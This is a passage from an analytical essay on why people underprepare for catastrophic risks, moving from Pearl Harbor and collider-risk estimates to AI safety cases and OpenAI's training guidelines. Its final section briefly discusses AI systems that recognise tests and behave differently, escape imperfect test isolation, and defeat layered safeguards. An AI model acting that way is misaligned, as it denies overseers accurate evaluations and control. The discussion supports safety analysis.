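But the Navy Department had withdrawn its verdict six months earlier. In June it warned its commanders that newer torpedoes had run well after shallower dives, and that they shouldn't assume any depth of water made a ship safe. It added that an attack was much more likely in 60 feet or more. Kimmel said afterwards that he hadn't expected torpedoes to work in the harbour. Perhaps he still believed the February letter, or perhaps the crowding was reason enough to do without nets. Either way, correcting the verdict wasn't enough to get anyone to prepare.

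The belief about torpedoes also explains only part of the disaster. A bomb destroyed the *Arizona*, and nearly half of the roughly 2,400 Americans who died were aboard it. The Navy hadn't ruled out an air attack. In January 1941 its civilian head, Frank Knox, had put attacks by bombers and torpedo planes at the top of a list of dangers to the base. Commanders thought a raid was possible but not likely enough to be worth the inconvenience of constant readiness. They expected war to begin elsewhere, and the Army parked its planes close together to guard against sabotage, which made them easy targets.

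### The warnings about AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI researchers can become complacent by predicting their own failure, which gives them an excuse not to plan for success. He criticizes a 2016 report by a panel of AI researchers, which said that superhuman robots probably weren't possible. Russell finds this strange from a field that had pursued human-level AI for decades. He compares it to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

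Yudkowsky's version, in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, depends less on anyone believing that something is impossible. He starts from an experiment, published by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In groups of three real students, somebody reported it 38 per cent of the time. The figure would have been about 98 per cent if each of the three had acted as students did alone.

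Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people react without embarrassment, and he expects no such signal before AI becomes dangerous. In his view, people can think a danger is quite possible and still do nothing because everyone around them looks calm. The experiment is good evidence that this happens in a waiting room, but weaker evidence that it happens in companies and governments, which employ people whose job is to raise alarms.

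In 2014 Paschal Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton pooled experiments in which researchers had raised people's sense of some risk, mostly to their health, and found a modest effect on behaviour. The average change was about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. A 2013 review of research on floods and other natural hazards, led by Gisela Wachinger, found that people who know they are in danger often don't prepare, because they trust the authorities to protect them or don't think they can do much themselves.

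No comparable experiment has tested whether calling superintelligence impossible makes AI developers less careful. The limited evidence from inside a company points to haste. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The account relies partly on unnamed employees, though the reporters saw messages. If it is accurate, a better estimate of what the models could do might not have changed the decision, because the executives didn't dispute the danger.

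### When the argument is wrong

Even a careful verdict needs some allowance for its own errors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much, using reports on whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

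P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-4,

or one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the report had called the catastrophe completely impossible, the first term would be zero and the answer would still be one in 10,000.

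Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals, where a mistake can kill, give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

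The collider reports had a flaw too. One influential analysis for the RHIC, a collider in New York State, put the danger from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere in it. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Physicists had been reassured by the Earth's long survival, but even if such disasters were common, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived.

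When Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure. The argument had been flawed, but its conclusion still held. That is a reason to keep P(X|not A) small in cases like this one, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
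| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 200 |

All four rows start from the same reported probability of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues use the second row as their example, and they admit that the number in the middle column is usually the hardest to estimate. Nothing in the formula prevents someone from making a danger look serious by writing 10 per cent there.

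Some probability estimates are too small to believe, because the argument behind them could be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that CERN's collider would make a dangerous black hole. Even if his argument had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 10^-34. The analysis he published with Steven Giddings was stronger than that remark, because it gave several separate reasons to think the collider was safe. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail only once in a million cases.

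Allowing for mistakes should reduce extreme confidence in either direction. A person who is 99.9999 per cent sure that superintelligence will kill everyone should become less sure. The adjustment makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk at 10 per cent.

### Believing too much

Overestimating an opponent can also do harm. In late 1957 American intelligence warned that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles early in the 1960s. The "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961 analysts used spy satellite photographs to put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Each side's weapons then gave the other a reason to build more.

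Satellites could settle the question of Soviet missiles, but critics of the AI debate, such as the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, complain that nothing could settle what a superintelligence would do. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he describes worry about AI as string theory for programmers, because it is enjoyable to think about and can't be tested by experiment. When told that one plan wouldn't work, someone who believes in the danger can always reply that a smarter mind would find another.

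The complaint that a claim can't be tested is fair when the claim leaves out the feat, the tools and the time. "It will find a way" fits any observation. A more specific claim, such as "A system with one ordinary laboratory could make a self-copying machine within a year", can turn out false, and we can look for evidence for or against it beforehand. The nanotechnology scenarios are partly this specific, since critics have been able to argue about particular reactions.

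Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay describes a good test for sceptics. He asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panelists offered answers, one about unloading a dishwasher and the other about a reading comprehension test. Believers should face the reverse question and name the most impressive feat they are confident a superintelligence couldn't perform in a month. If they can't name one that doesn't break a law of physics, their claims about that month have very little content.

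An unlimited claim also causes trouble for anyone who multiplies probabilities by stakes. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save 10^20 lives by magic in return. If you give the promise one chance in 10^15 of being true, the offer is worth 100,000 lives on average. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. The same argument would work for any stranger who made such a promise, so it can't be a good reason to pay this one.

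*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less evidence people need before looking into it. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after NASA dismissed engineers' warnings. The principle seems open to the objection about tiny probabilities, but the paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection if those probabilities rest on evidence of their own, but not if someone arrived at 10 per cent only because nobody could prove the danger impossible.

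Ord and his co-authors consider a similar objection, that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. For AI, the possible harms on the two sides don't obviously cancel. An unnecessary delay might postpone medical treatments, for example, and an unnecessary race to stay ahead could make accidents more likely.

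Cegłowski also thinks worrying about distant dangers distracts people from present ones. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it wouldn't. He compares people who worry about superintelligence to physicists who thought only about the atmosphere and forgot that they were making nuclear weapons. He would rather they worried about how companies and governments use AI against people now.

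Only one large study has tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read about AI as a threat to human existence. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured what people said, and it is harder to fund work on both kinds of harm than to worry about both. A regulator with ten inspectors would have to divide them between checking a hiring program and checking a system that might escape.

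In June 2026, thoughtpeddler opened a discussion thread, *Superintelligence*, in which readers returned to Cegłowski's talk. One reader pointed out that the physicists could dismiss the possibility of the atmosphere burning because they had numbers for it, and that nobody has such numbers for AI. That is a good reply to Cegłowski's comparison, but it isn't evidence that the numbers for AI would be bad if we had them.

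A commenter in the same thread was fatalistic about AI, writing that "Physics allows it, so it will happen" and concluding that people should plan for it instead of trying to prevent it. Another answered that physics also allows abundant electricity without fossil fuels, yet building it still takes endless money and argument. The second commenter is right that physical possibility doesn't guarantee anyone will pay for something, but is also too confident in saying that people could "easily stop" AI tomorrow, since many companies and governments would have to agree.

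Alarm doesn't usually make people give up. In a 2015 review of experiments on frightening messages, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the messages generally changed behaviour in the intended direction, and more so when they included advice on what to do. The experiments dealt with dangers that an individual can act on, such as smoking, so they may be weak evidence of how people respond to a danger they think nobody can stop.

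### A parody of impossibility arguments

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 April Fools' paper by Ben Garfinkel and coauthors including Anders Sandberg and Max Tegmark, gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because people vary in height, weight and girth. Another is that a person together with a machine will always be larger than the machine alone.

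The paper jokingly argues that machines can't be larger than people. Cranes are larger, so its arguments must be wrong. But people seriously make the same arguments about intelligence, and the paper is effective against those. If "intelligence has many dimensions" showed that no machine could be smarter than a person, "size has many dimensions" would show that no machine could be bigger. The paper doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, let alone near or dangerous, and it has no bearing on arguments about missing data or slow experiments.

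Cegłowski instead looks at who believes a claim. He says that if robed strangers came to the door with a persuasive case for joining them, most people would be right to refuse even if they couldn't find the error. This is a reasonable shortcut for someone with no time to study the case, but in 1933 it would have favoured Rutherford over Szilard.

### "The system cannot do this"

AI developers now judge that their own products cannot do certain things. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industries where failures can kill have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release.

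The simplest kind of safety case is an argument that the system can't do the harm. In an earlier account of its plans, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so ability tests were enough evidence for the time being. Under this approach, how much protection a system gets depends explicitly on a judgment about what it can't do. But AISI tied its judgment to existing models and continued testing, and it planned safety cases for more advanced systems before anyone had built them. The officers who judged Enigma secure had no comparable way to test their conclusion.

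An inability claim depends on three others: that the harm requires a particular ability, that the tests would reveal that ability if the system had it, and that nothing will add it later. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each and they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 14 per cent. Pearl Harbor is an example of the third claim failing. The US Navy's estimate that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed 75 feet of water was reasonable for the torpedoes it knew, but Japan attached wooden fins that let them work in shallower water. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a new tool, further training or a thousand copies working together.

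Even if nothing changes, tests can miss rare behaviour. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, warns of problems that are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. Suppose a system does something dangerous in 3 of every 1,000 uses. A run of 1,000 tests would miss it about 5 per cent of the time, and a million uses would then produce about 3,000 incidents. This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a system that recognizes a test may behave differently.

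OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It treats a full safety case as a goal, and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

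Several of the rules address the weaknesses of a judgment that a model can't do something. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected training if a new discovery undermines the case. The dissenting report should help with a worry raised in the same discussion that quotes Clymer, that people who set out to argue for safety may convince themselves of it. But the dissenter and the reviewers work for the company, and the executives whom Frenkel and colleagues describe already had a warning and a schedule. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doesn't know whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be a vast improvement if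 OpenAI really followed them.

Incidents in 2026 showed that test environments don't always isolate the systems inside them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now combines isolation with monitoring and other safeguards, much as Giddings and Mangano combined arguments. This works well only if the safeguards fail independently. If two independent safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time, both fail once in 10,000 cases. But a system clever enough to get past one may also get past the other. If the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail once in 200 cases.

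*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, objects to any plan that starts from a list of worrying scenarios. It argues that no list is complete, and that a system that surpasses people in unprecedented ways may do things nobody could have expected. The objection is correct, but no safety case could ever answer it, which is the fault Cegłowski complained of. MIRI also wants developers to estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the benefits. Nobody can reliably quantify dangers that are impossible to foresee, so the decision would depend on how much developers assumed about them.

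According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed that the industry limit how far AI surpasses people until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough, starting with reliable monitoring of what a model does. It suggests setting the limits partly by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. This measure is easy to compare between models, but it doesn't show which harmful things a model can do, so developers would still need tests for those.
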